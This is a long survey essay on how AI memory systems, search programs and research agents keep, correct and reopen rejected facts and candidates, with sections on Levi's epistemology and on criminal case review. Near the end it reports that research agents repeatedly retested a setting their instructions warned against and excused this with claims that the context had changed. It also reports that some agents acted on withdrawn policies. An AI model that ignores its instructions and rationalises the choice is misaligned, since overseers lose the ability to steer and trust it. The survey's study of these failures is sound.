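Qin and Lu tested rollback on 140 cases from a simulated household. In each case, one message gives an object's location, and a second wrongly says the object has moved. A later message retracts the move without repeating the original location. In half of the comparison, 32 unrelated events separate the mistake from the retraction. The table shows how often each system returned to the original location, counting only cases in which it had first accepted the mistake.

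| Memory | Immediate retraction | Retraction after 32 other events |
|---|---|---|
| Provenant Memory | 100% | 100% |
| The same program, deleting old values | 0% | 0% |
| Message archive, reading the ten closest matches | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% |

Deletion was bound to score 0%, because the original location appeared nowhere else. Graphiti's result is more informative. It still had the original location in every case, marked as no longer valid, but the location was not recoverable because Graphiti stored the retraction as one more fact and had no operation for reopening an old one. Its second figure rests on only 16 cases, because with so many other events it rarely accepted the mistake. The archive, which had no links, did almost as well as Provenant Memory, so for a single retraction, keeping the text mattered much more than how the program organized it.

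Deciding which value is current as each message arrives helped more when changes accumulated. After one object had moved eight times, with the moves of four others mixed in, the archive gave the current location only 25% of the time, compared with 100% for Provenant Memory. The archive usually retrieved the right messages, but the model couldn't work out their order. When given only that object's moves, in order, the model scored 94.3%.

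In another 140 cases, two reports put an object in different places, and nothing indicated which was right until a later check. Provenant Memory flagged every conflict before the check and gave the right location in 97.9% of cases after it. The archive detected 96.4% of the conflicts but gave the right location in only 57.1% of cases after the check. Graphiti usually picked one report on arrival and gave the right location in 39.3% of cases. A contested entry resembles Belnap's value "told both", except that later evidence can settle it.

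### Results on ordinary conversation

The advantage mostly disappeared on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Provenant Memory answered 52.6% correctly, and HippoRAG-v2, which keeps every record and resolves conflicts when someone asks a question, answered 50.8%, a difference well within chance. The version of Provenant Memory that scored 52.6% simply retrieved individual messages, so the graph doesn't explain that score.

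On the 78 questions about facts that had changed, settling values on arrival did worse than reading the original messages:

| Method | Correct answers | Outdated answers, where one was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve messages | 69.2% | 24.1% |
| Retrieve messages, then drop the older of two that conflict | 65.4% | 9.3% |
| Settle on arrival, small extraction model | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| Settle on arrival, larger extraction model | 61.5% | 20.4% |

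People often mention a change in passing. In one history, an amount rises from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the small model extracted neither figure. The larger model extracted both, but across the histories the program often failed to match facts about the same attribute. It stored 20,141 facts in 18,050 entries, and many old values therefore stayed current under a slightly different name. Dropping the older message for all 500 questions lowered accuracy to 45.6%, because a question such as how many films someone has watched needs the earlier messages too.

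Other memories that keep replaced facts score higher on this benchmark. Wang's Engram reached 83.6%, compared with 73.2% for a model that read the whole history, and *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) reports 92.8%. Both used stronger models than Qin and Lu's 4-billion-parameter model, so the scores don't show how much keeping old facts contributed. Wang also had to give the model some of the original messages, because the extracted facts alone lost details.

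### Fixed rules for replacement

In Provenant Memory, a language model decides whether a new value replaces an old one. Islam and colleagues leave that decision to fixed rules in their program, LEDGER, and use the model only to extract facts and match questions to them. Messages from the user, results from tools and changes to code have a trust level of 3, documents have 2, and the assistant's own statements have 1. A new value replaces the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. Their example follows the database that a payment service uses:

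| Day | Source | Claim | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Makes it current |
| 3 | README file | Postgres 12 | Files it as disputed |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Adds the message as further support |
| 9 | Migration log | PostgreSQL 16 | Makes 16 current and ends the period for 14 |
| 12 | User | "Forget the database" | Erases every value and notes that a deletion took place |

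On day 10, the program can still answer that the service used version 14 on day 6. Under another rule, a claim that only the assistant has made stays unconfirmed until a more trusted source repeats it.

On simulated coding projects held out for the final test, LEDGER with an added search over old messages answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that read the whole history. In development runs, the rules helped most when a document or the assistant had contradicted the user. LEDGER without the search answered 62 of those 67 questions correctly, and the model with the whole history answered 31. But Islam and colleagues built the simulated projects around the same ranking of sources that LEDGER uses, so the results show that it follows the ranking without showing that the ranking is right. The ranking also prevents a new and accurate document from overriding an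 outdated remark by the user.

The rules also have no equivalent of Provenant Memory's rollback. If the user said on day 10 that the migration had failed, without naming a version, no rule would make version 14 current again.

### Following a change to the conclusions drawn from it

Replacing a fact doesn't correct the conclusions that an agent has already drawn from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their program as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. It gives each memory one of four statuses: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. Suppose an agent remembers that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January, bases a recommendation on this memory, and uses the recommendation in a travel plan. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, the program marks the memory as superseded. It then follows the links from that memory and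 marks the recommendation as needing verification and the plan as historical only. A similar memory that doesn't depend on whether rooms are available stays active.

Over 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. Most of the gain came from a separate check for questions worded as if an outdated fact were still true, the kind models did poorly on in *STALE*. Removing that check lowered accuracy from 99% to 83%. Removing the cascade through dependent memories raised errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old memories, so the model's input nearly always included the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the links by hand. Each case contained a single piece of news, so the test didn't check whether the program would reactivate the plan if a room became free. A rival method that rewrote old memories in place failed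 most clearly, answering only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

A cascade can also reopen too much. In the simulations in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction. If a conclusion needs only one of two facts, and both were true, it still holds when one of them turns false. When a language model recorded only the facts that materially supported each conclusion, it missed up to half of the dependent conclusions, but the links it did record led to 95% to 100% of the outdated ones. Random links of the same number and accuracy led to only about two-thirds of the outdated conclusions.

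The model's selection worked because it almost always included a certificate, a set of premises sufficient to guarantee the conclusion. Suppose the laboratory rejects K if either of two assays is negative, and both are. Each negative result is then a certificate. If the program has linked the rejection only to the first assay, it can ignore a fault in the second, because K stays rejected. If the first is faulty, the program works out the conclusion again from both assays, finds that the second still counts against K, and links the rejection to the second. The program therefore doesn't need to monitor every premise, provided it can still find the ones it doesn't monitor.

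Selective links of this kind reduced the number of conclusions the program had to work out again by 44% to 57%. However, one of the models used about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) per simulated history to choose the links, and the links saved only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. The savings also depend on conclusions having more support than they need. On a public benchmark in which each answer depended on a chain of single facts, 94% to 100% of the affected conclusions changed.

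A program that finds an outdated conclusion may still fail to correct it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested values such as a user's "important contacts", defined by how many recent meetings the user had with each person. When such a value changed, four open-weight models worked out the new one correctly at most 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 91.8% of the time when it could read every relevant record. Links to the records a model had cited also missed records that became relevant later.

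*MemTX* (2026) describes a cascade that covers actions as well as beliefs. It reverses actions where possible. If an action can't be reversed, as with some refunds, the cascade logs that a mistaken belief led to the action.

### From simple facts to hypotheses

Nearly all of these tests use facts with one current value, such as a location or a database version. A newer statement about such a fact usually replaces an older one, and Qin and Lu's tests of updates score answers on that basis. In science, several rival hypotheses can be open at once, and a later experiment doesn't automatically outrank an earlier one.

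The expired reagent raises another difficulty because the notice about lot 7 mentions neither K nor E, whereas the message in the retraction test states which value was wrong. Provenant Memory would probably file the notice under a new attribute and leave "K does not block E" current, even though that claim is linked to the assay. If someone had recorded the links, PACMI's cascade could follow them from lot 7 to the assay and then to the rejection of K, but it would only mark the rejection as doubtful. Restoring K would require a search like PACMI's followed by a rollback like Provenant Memory's, and neither program was tested on that combination.

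### Costs of keeping everything

Provenant Memory used about 157,000 tokens to extract the facts from one chat history. Reading the extracted facts instead of the original messages saves about 2,300 tokens per question, so the savings exceed the tokens used for extraction after roughly 70 questions. Storage needs are small at this scale, at about 3.4 megabytes per history, but the store never shrinks.

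A false retraction can do as much damage as a false update. Qin and Lu acknowledge that their program doesn't weigh the authority of sources, so an unreliable message can displace a well-supported value. The old value is still in the store, but someone has to notice the mistake before restoring it. LEDGER's trust levels would block some of these messages, but also some correct ones.

Agents can also act on retained facts that have been replaced. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy (for example, that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release) and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Marking a policy as withdrawn did not protect the agents, because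 they received only its text and not its status. Shen and colleagues recommend checking whether a record is still valid each time an agent reads it.

### When the law or the user requires deletion

Agent memories have to delete some information completely. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and marking a value as superseded doesn't satisfy that right. Qin and Lu note that their program would have to delete the nodes, the search index entries and everything derived from them. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found that Graphiti has no operation for purging the memories that match a query.

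Derived memories make deletion difficult. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), researchers planted 35 secrets in an agent's conversations, and the model that wrote the agent's memories copied 14 of the secrets word for word into a derived memory. The paper proposes encrypting each memory with a key computed from the keys of its sources, so that destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable. But a summary may draw on more than a hundred messages, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. The partial links that were good enough for correcting conclusions don't help with deletion, because a summary can repeat a secret that didn't affect its conclusion.

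LEDGER erases a value along with its history, and the version that stores old messages also erases any that mention the value. In tests where users described what they wanted forgotten, no deleted value reached the answering model, though copies could remain in backups and logs.

Deleting evidence is also different from finding a fault in it. Suppose a patient withdraws consent, and a research group has to delete a result that counted against a hypothesis. A program that treated the missing result like a failed justification would restore the hypothesis, even though nobody had found a fault in the result. A marker like LEDGER's, which records that a value was deleted but not what it was, could prevent this, but it would not help anyone judge how strong the deleted evidence had been.

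## Search programs that keep discarded candidates

Provenant Memory keeps an old value because it may turn out to be current. In a search program, keeping a rejected candidate can be useful even when it is worse than its rivals, because it can still lead to a candidate better than any of them.

The simplest kind of search program, a hill climber, stores a single candidate. It makes a change, tests the result, and keeps whichever version scores higher. Suppose the candidate is a coding program that can only rewrite whole files, and it solves 40% of its test problems. Adding a tool that edits single lines lowers this to 35%, because the program's instructions still describe the old method. Updating the instructions as well would raise it to 50%, but the hill climber has already deleted the 35% version. It is stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the candidate worse even though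 a better one exists further away. If it kept discarded candidates in an archive, it could return to the 35% version and update the instructions.

The two reasons for keeping a candidate require different rules for when to revisit it. A candidate kept because it may be right should return if the reason for rejecting it turns out to be wrong. The fair-stream theorem, for example, depends on a learner being able to promote a world that a false report had demoted. But this rule would never bring back the version that scored 35%, because its test was accurate. The search needs another way to decide which rejected candidates to revisit.

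### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays fixed while the agents rewrite the code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming problems instead. It repeats four steps:

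1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a second language model read the log of a problem the parent failed, and propose an improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Only about half of the new agents passed the last step on one of the benchmarks, and the program discarded the others.

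If an agent solves a fraction α of its test problems and has n working children, its weight in the choice of parent is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor favors high scores and the second favors agents with few children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. With three invented agents, the rule works out as follows:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
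|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

A scores much higher than B, but B is the most likely parent because A already has four children. Every agent in the archive without a perfect score has a weight above zero, so the program can return to any of them. It doesn't need a record of why an agent scored badly to do this.

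### What the archive added

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 results used models that are now well out of date, so comparing versions of the method is more informative than the scores themselves. The Polyglot column below uses a sample of 50 problems.

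| New agents branch from | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with no archive builds on its latest agent even when that agent is worse than the one before, so it isn't a hill climber. Going back to the best agent accounts for 16.7 of the 27 points between the top and bottom rows on SWE-bench. The other 10.3 points come from being able to branch from weaker agents as well. The ancestry of the winning SWE-bench agent fits this explanation. In rounds 4 and 56, a new agent on that line scored below its parent, and further changes then produced an agent that outscored all its predecessors.

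The scores are noisy, however. The winning Polyglot agent fell from 38.0% on the sample to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a drop nearly as large as the eight-point gap between the first two rows. Some low-scoring agents may also have been better than their scores suggested. If so, the archive helped partly by keeping candidates that the test had ranked too low, which is the first reason for keeping them rather than the second.

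A run of the full version on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with no archive cost about $10,000. Storing old code is cheap, but testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350, and the full version produced more working agents to test. The comparison doesn't show which version would do better on the same budget.

Later programs have kept the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This comes closer to measuring the agent's value as a starting point for later agents than its own score does. *Hyperagents* (2026) uses a selection rule much like the original, though its researchers have begun to explore letting the program improve the rule as well.

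### AlphaEvolve, and a search that keeps one program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator runs and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how the database avoids filling up with near-copies of one program. The database can split the programs into islands that evolve separately, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. With MAP-Elites, a weak program can survive if it is the best of its type. But *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the database deletes low-ranked programs when it is full.

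An archive isn't always necessary. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a search that keeps only the best program so far. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edited versions of that program, and the best of them replaces it if it scores at least as well. Their best results came close to AlphaEvolve's or beat them:

| Problem | Better score | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve |
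|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | Higher | 2.635983 | 2.635863 |
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem | Lower | 0.380898 | 0.380923 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |

On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several top programs, adding random or deliberately different old ones, and running 64 separate subpopulations. All of these lowered the score.

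The weak result on sets probably has little to do with the missing archive. The starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known solutions use far larger ones. Another run, with a different model and a hint about this, reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) similarly found that the choice of search space matters far more for mathematical bounds than the search algorithm.

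Hill Sampling may avoid getting stuck because a language model can change several things in one edit. The model could add the line-editing tool and update the instructions together, skipping the 35% version. Hill Sampling also makes hundreds of attempts per round, which a program can score with little compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine can try only a few new agents at a time, and it needs agents that produce good children, but an agent's own score measures this only indirectly. An archive is probably more useful under those conditions, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

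### Going back within one problem

A solver working on a single problem also has to abandon some attempts and return to earlier points. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small language models to do this. At each turn, the model adds a step, gives a final answer, or names an earlier step to return to. The best place to return to is the latest point from which a solution is still possible. If a Sudoku solver makes a mistake at step 3 and discovers it at step 6, it should go back to step 2. Going back to step 5 would leave the mistake in place, and starting again would discard two good steps.

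The models first learned from correct solutions. They then attempted problems while a checking program identified the branches that failed. Each failure became a training example that showed where to go back. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | No training | Correct solutions only | Failed branches too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 0% | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 11% | 65% | 82% |
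| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 0% | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 0% | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In the hidden graph task, the model looks for a route through a network but sees only the exits from its current position, so a wrong turn may not show until several moves later. The trained model went back about twice per problem, and 48% of its returns were to exactly the right point. In Blocksworld, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks, returning was less important. Of the nearly 700 problems that only the fully trained model solved, going back helped with about 11%. The additional training examples probably explain much of the remaining gain. (The paper's abstract gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but its detailed results show 21.)

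When the model goes back, the program deletes the failed steps from the prompt, and the model may then repeat them. Beresnev and colleagues found that inserting a short note on what had failed, and why, improved results on Sudoku without restoring the deleted steps. Tripling the training on failed branches improved the model's choices of where to return but usually reduced the number of puzzles it solved.

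This method requires extra sampling and checking during training, and the notes lengthen the prompt. It also depends on a program that can check every step exactly, which is rarely available in science. *ReAgent* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied a looser version to questions that require several documents. When statements from different agents conflict, a supervisor looks for a minimal conflicting set, like one of de Kleer's nogoods, and returns the agents to an earlier consistent state. The system did about 6% better on average than the baseline models.

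These solvers return to an earlier point because it may still lead to the right answer. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives evidence for keeping rival conclusions for the same reason. An agent that stored only the likeliest conclusion on each subject acted on overconfident and often incorrect memories.

### Wrong answers that help

An answer can also be useful even if it never turns out to be right. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tests this by showing and hiding wrong answers. A language model writes five messages in different roles, each proposing an answer with some reasoning. An integrator, which is the same model with different instructions, reads them and gives its own answer. The researchers then remove one message and run the integrator again. They define the message's value as the integrator's probability of answering correctly with the message minus its probability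 without it.

In one engineering problem, all five messages proposed wrong answers. One of them contained a formula that gives the correct thickness, 7.00 mm, but its proposed answer was 1.73 mm. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs when it saw all five messages, and in none of 20 runs without that message. It was right in 19 of 20 runs when a different message was removed instead.

The researchers used 1,000 problems for each of two models. For Gemma, they retested 73 wrong messages that had seemed to help, using 20 new runs for each. The benefit appeared again for 34 of them. By the most cautious estimate, about 21 would have done so by chance. In a separate test, the helpful messages raised accuracy by 20 points compared with neutral text of the same length, so the benefit came from their content.

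The evidence for keeping wrong answers is still limited. For the other model, gpt-oss, only 3 of 23 messages helped again. The Gemma result no longer passes the cautious test if one of the five benchmarks is left out, and across all the Gemma problems, reading five messages did no better than solving the problem alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a program to choose which message to remove, but it did no better than choosing at random. When they did select messages successfully, they used the correct answers and many repeated runs, which a system facing a new problem doesn't have.

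Checking the individual claims in a wrong answer may be more practical than trying to predict its value. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes three models that all gave wrong answers to a mathematics competition problem, then reached the right answer after checking specific claims in one another's reasoning.

### Records of failed experiments

AI research agents can apply lessons from their failures to later projects. In *EvoScientist* (2026), a language model decides whether a research proposal failed and writes down the lessons for later agents. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested whether such records help. A separate agent records what the first agent tried, what happened, how widely the failure applies, and what to try instead. The next agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason.

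The first test used 38 scientific coding tasks. The first attempt solved 12 of them, and a second attempt with no information about the first solved no more than 12.

| Information from earlier failures | Tasks solved | Typical tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One record of one failed attempt | 14 | 53,000 |
| Code and error messages, over three attempts | 17 | 56,000 |
| One record summarizing three failed attempts | 18 | 101,000 |

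Agents solved one more task with the summary record than with the raw error messages, but they used almost twice as many tokens and were allowed a fourth attempt. The record is shorter than the raw messages, so writing it could save tokens overall if many later agents read it.

In a second test, on three problems in mathematical physics, agents with no records solved none, those with records of successes solved one, and those with records of failures solved all three. The sample was tiny, and the store held 43 records of failures but only 15 of successes. Some of the failure records also named a method that worked, and one gave a setting that had already succeeded from the same starting conditions. The test therefore doesn't show whether agents benefited from knowing what failed or from knowing what to do instead. The failed methods stayed rejected, but their records helped agents reach other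 methods.

Records of failures have also helped agents with tasks other than research. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an agent with stored successes and corrections of failures succeeded at 96.3% of simulated household tasks, compared with 86.8% when the researchers removed the corrections.

Records help only if they reach the agent and it acts on them. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent whose summary of past attempts copied the first line of each report. That line was the same standard opening in every report, so the summary contained nothing useful until the agent corrected it. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), the agents' instructions included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and should not be tested again. The agents still tested it at least six times, and justified repeating failed settings by claiming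 that the context had changed.

Sometimes the context really is different, so a system that blocked every repeat would also block legitimate retries. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) defines a measure that counts a proposal as a bad repeat only if it makes the same change by the same mechanism as a rejected trial and offers no new reason to expect a better result. Someone still has to judge whether the reason is good, since the agents that kept returning to 100 epochs also had reasons.

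## When a closed question should be reopened

The agents that kept testing 100 epochs had a reason each time, so requiring a reason isn't enough to block bad requests to reopen a question. A system also needs a standard for which reasons are good enough and how much effort to spend on each.

### What brings a question back

The table compares the three scientific episodes with two more cases, criminal convictions in England and the claim that vaccines cause autism.

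| Question | What closed it | What stayed on record | What reopened it | Cost of reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do bacteria cause ulcers? | Failed earlier claims, successful acid treatments, a large negative study | Sightings of the bacteria, and the method of the negative study | Better tissue samples and a silver stain | A study of 100 patients, then about ten years of trials |
| Have the continents moved? | Objections to the mechanism and to Wegener's reasoning | Matching rocks, fossils and glacial deposits | Magnetic measurements | Years of surveys on land and at sea |
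| Does cold fusion produce heat? | Failed replications and conflict with nuclear physics | Published claims, without full details of the method | Google's decision to pay for new tests | About $10 million |
| Was this person wrongly convicted? | A verdict and, usually, a failed appeal | Case files and sometimes forensic samples | New evidence or argument | About £7,000 per completed case |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Dozens of studies that found no link | The studies and their data | New leadership at the US health department | A multimillion-dollar research program, and any harm from fewer vaccinations |

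The most direct reason to reopen a question is that the basis for rejecting the hypothesis has failed, as when the notice about lot 7 discredited the assay. A program that records its justifications can respond to this without anyone deciding to recheck the question. New evidence or instruments can also reopen a question even if the old objection still holds. The ocean floor is as strong as Wegener's critics thought, but magnetic measurements showed that the continents had moved anyway.

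Anomalies, or results that the accepted view can't explain, can also build up until a rejected hypothesis deserves another look. But they are easy to ignore. For example, ulcer doctors didn't reconsider the bacterial hypothesis when Lieber found that an antibiotic lowered stomach ammonia.

These triggers work only if somebody notices them. With a scheduled check, an organization re-examines old decisions at a set time, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. This can catch errors nobody has complained about, but most of the effort goes into rechecking decisions that were right.

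Google's cold fusion project had no clear trigger of this kind. The main argument for it was how valuable a positive result would be, so a rule for reopening questions has to account for the potential benefits as well as the evidence.

### Levi's two grounds

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought people need reasons to change their beliefs but not to keep them. Tamminga's *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (2003) explains that for Levi a settled belief has probability 1. Someone who holds it leaves the alternatives out of consideration instead of giving them a small probability. But "certainty does not imply incorrigibility", so they can still change their mind later.

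This makes it hard to justify giving up a belief. Someone who holds a belief regards it as true, so from their point of view dropping it can't remove an error and only loses information. Levi allows two grounds for giving up a belief.

One reason to reopen a closed question is an accidental contradiction. People rely on routines such as trusting their eyes or consulting an expert, and even a good routine sometimes produces a result that contradicts a settled belief. Suppose chemists are certain that compound K doesn't block enzyme E, but a routine assay indicates that it does. They can stop trusting the assay, give up the belief about K, or suspend judgment on both.

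An inconsistent set of beliefs leaves no possibilities open, so it offers no guidance on which beliefs to give up. Levi conceded in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine* (2003), a reply to Olsson, that this choice can't be an ordinary decision. Instead, people can follow a routine they designed while their beliefs were still consistent. For example, a laboratory might decide in advance to repeat any assay that contradicts a settled result.

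The other ground is that a rejected theory deserves a hearing, perhaps because it explains anomalies. A geologist in the 1950s who was certain that the continents had never moved would have had to treat the magnetic evidence as a mistake. To judge drift fairly, the geologist would have had to suspend that belief before using the evidence to decide between the two views. Levi requires the benefits of the hearing to outweigh the information lost by suspending the belief.

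In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Seidenfeld describes a similar step for two people who are certain of incompatible claims. Each can retreat to a neutral position, and they can then run an experiment together. They do this out of respect for each other's opinion, and without that respect neither has a reason to move. This is a weakness if respect is the only reason to reconsider a rejected view. The Greek authorities had little respect for John Lykoudis, but a trial of 100 patients would have been just as informative whoever proposed it.

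Levi also gave a rule for closing a question again. In the simplest version, an inquirer with k possible answers rejects any answer whose probability is below b/k, where b is a number from 0 to 1 that measures boldness. With two answers and a boldness of 0.1, the inquirer rejects an answer once its probability falls below 5%. A bolder inquirer closes questions sooner and makes more mistakes.

### Open in principle, closed in practice

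Many Bayesians hold that no question about the world is fully closed, because a rejected hypothesis should keep a probability above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken.

The disagreement affects how one decides whether to look again. If the chemists are certain that K doesn't block E, they must regard the chance that a new assay will reveal a mistake as zero, so the expected benefit of catching one is also zero and can't justify running the assay. Levi therefore needs separate grounds for opening a question. A Bayesian can weigh the benefits and drawbacks directly, but has to assign a probability to a mistake.

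Bayesians also have to stop working on most questions, both to leave time for new ones and to give other people answers they can rely on. If a court reheard the same case whenever someone asked, it would have little time for new cases, and nobody could plan around a verdict.

Repeated testing can also introduce errors. A test that wrongly gives a positive result 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A group that retests a hypothesis until it gets a positive result will therefore often revive a false one, unless it also counts the negative results.

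### An expected-value rule

A simple rule is to reopen a question if the chance of correctly overturning the verdict, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost of the inquiry plus the expected cost of a mistaken reversal. In symbols:

πsB > C + (1 − π)fL

Here π is the base rate, the proportion of similar rejections that are wrong. B is the benefit of correcting a wrong rejection, C is the value of the resources the inquiry uses, and L is the loss from overturning a correct rejection. The inquiry detects a wrong rejection with probability s and overturns a correct one with probability f.

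Suppose recovering a compound that really blocks E is worth $200,000 to the laboratory, and restoring a useless one would waste $20,000. The chemists can repeat the assay for $500 or pay $50,000 for a full study. These figures are invented.

| | Repeat assay | Full study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a wrong rejection | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of overturning a correct rejection | 5% | 1% |
| Net value at a base rate of 0.1% | −$1,319 | −$50,004 |
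| Net value at a base rate of 1% | $310 | −$48,238 |
| Net value at a base rate of 10% | $16,600 | −$30,580 |
| Net value at a base rate of 40% | $70,900 | $28,280 |
| Base rate needed to break even | 0.8% | 26% |

At a base rate of 1%, for example, repeating the assay has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $1,800. The assay costs $500, and the expected cost of a mistaken reversal is 0.99 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $990, so the expected net gain is $310.

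Nobody knows the exact base rate, but the chemists only have to judge whether it is above the break-even point. A trigger helps them do this. Before the notice about lot 7, the relevant rate was the rate for all compounds with a negative assay. Afterwards, it is the rate for compounds whose only negative assay used an expired reagent, which is probably much higher. Without a trigger, even a $500 check can waste money if there are thousands of old rejections and almost all are right.

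The cost of a mistaken reversal can matter more than the cost of the inquiry. Suppose restoring a useless compound would lead to a failed clinical trial and lose $2 million instead of $20,000. At a base rate of 10%, the net value is −$72,500 if the chemists act on the repeat assay alone and −$48,400 if they go straight to the full study. But they could repeat the assay first, pay for the study only if the assay is positive, and restore K only if both are positive. If the two tests err independently, this has a net value of about $9,500, because repeating the assay first avoids most of the spending on studies and the study catches most of the assay's false positives.

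### Reopening criminal convictions

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which started work in 1997, applies a similar two-step procedure to convictions and sentences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It investigates possible miscarriages of justice, usually after normal appeals have failed. It can't overturn a conviction, but it can refer one to an appeal court if there is a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold it. The CCRC says a referral normally requires evidence or an argument that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal, though it can waive this requirement in exceptional circumstances.

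The CCRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows how the threshold works in practice. In the year to March 2026, the Commission received 1,841 applications and completed 1,463 cases, 798 after a brief initial check and 665 after a detailed review. It referred 45 cases, or 6.8% of the detailed reviews and 3.1% of all completed cases. Appeal courts decided 28 referred cases that year and allowed 22 (79%). Since 1997 the Commission has made around 900 referrals, and more than 600 people have obtained justice as a result.

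A success rate of 79% doesn't show that the threshold is right. If the Commission referred only near-certain cases, the rate would be even higher, but more innocent people would stay in prison. To judge the threshold, we would need to know the success rate of the weakest cases the Commission refers.

The test also makes referrals depend on how willing judges are to overturn convictions. In an earlier year the Commission referred only 19 of 1,439 applications and blamed this partly on its low success rate in court, according to The Justice Gap's *Miscarriage watchdog blames drop in referrals on ‘low success rate’*.

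Requiring something new keeps people from repeating a failed appeal, but it also blocks some good cases. The Justice Gap's *Miscarriages of justice watchdog struggling to refer weakest convictions back to courts* reports research that found that the convictions with the weakest cases at trial are the hardest to refer. If a jury convicted someone on weak evidence and nothing has turned up since, the weakness of the evidence isn't new. In science, a fresh look at old evidence can be enough to reopen a question, as when Marshall noticed which stain Palmer had failed to use. The Commission could count a point like that as a new argument, but only if nobody had raised it before.

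Failing to reopen a case can do serious harm. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he didn't commit. The Commission twice declined to refer his case before new DNA evidence led the Court of Appeal to quash his conviction in 2023. According to The Justice Gap, Vera Baird, who now chairs the Commission, wrote that its failure had caused "a massive loss of confidence".

After a review of that case, the Commission introduced a scheduled check of old convictions for rape and murder. It started with 5,695 cases from before 2016 and excluded 55% because nobody disputed who had committed the act, as when a defendant claimed self-defense. By March 2026, its staff had examined 728 of the remaining 2,553 and made further inquiries in 69 of those. So far, three cases have produced new forensic evidence, some of which supports the original conviction. The program received £1 million to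 set up and has £750,000 for 2026–27. It is too early to calculate a rate of wrongful convictions because most of the cases have not yet been examined.

The Commission has also arranged a trigger that takes less work. It will be able to flag unidentified crime-scene DNA profiles in the national database and be alerted to any later match. Like a recorded justification, the flag connects a new sample to an old case, even if the police officer handling the sample has never heard of the case.

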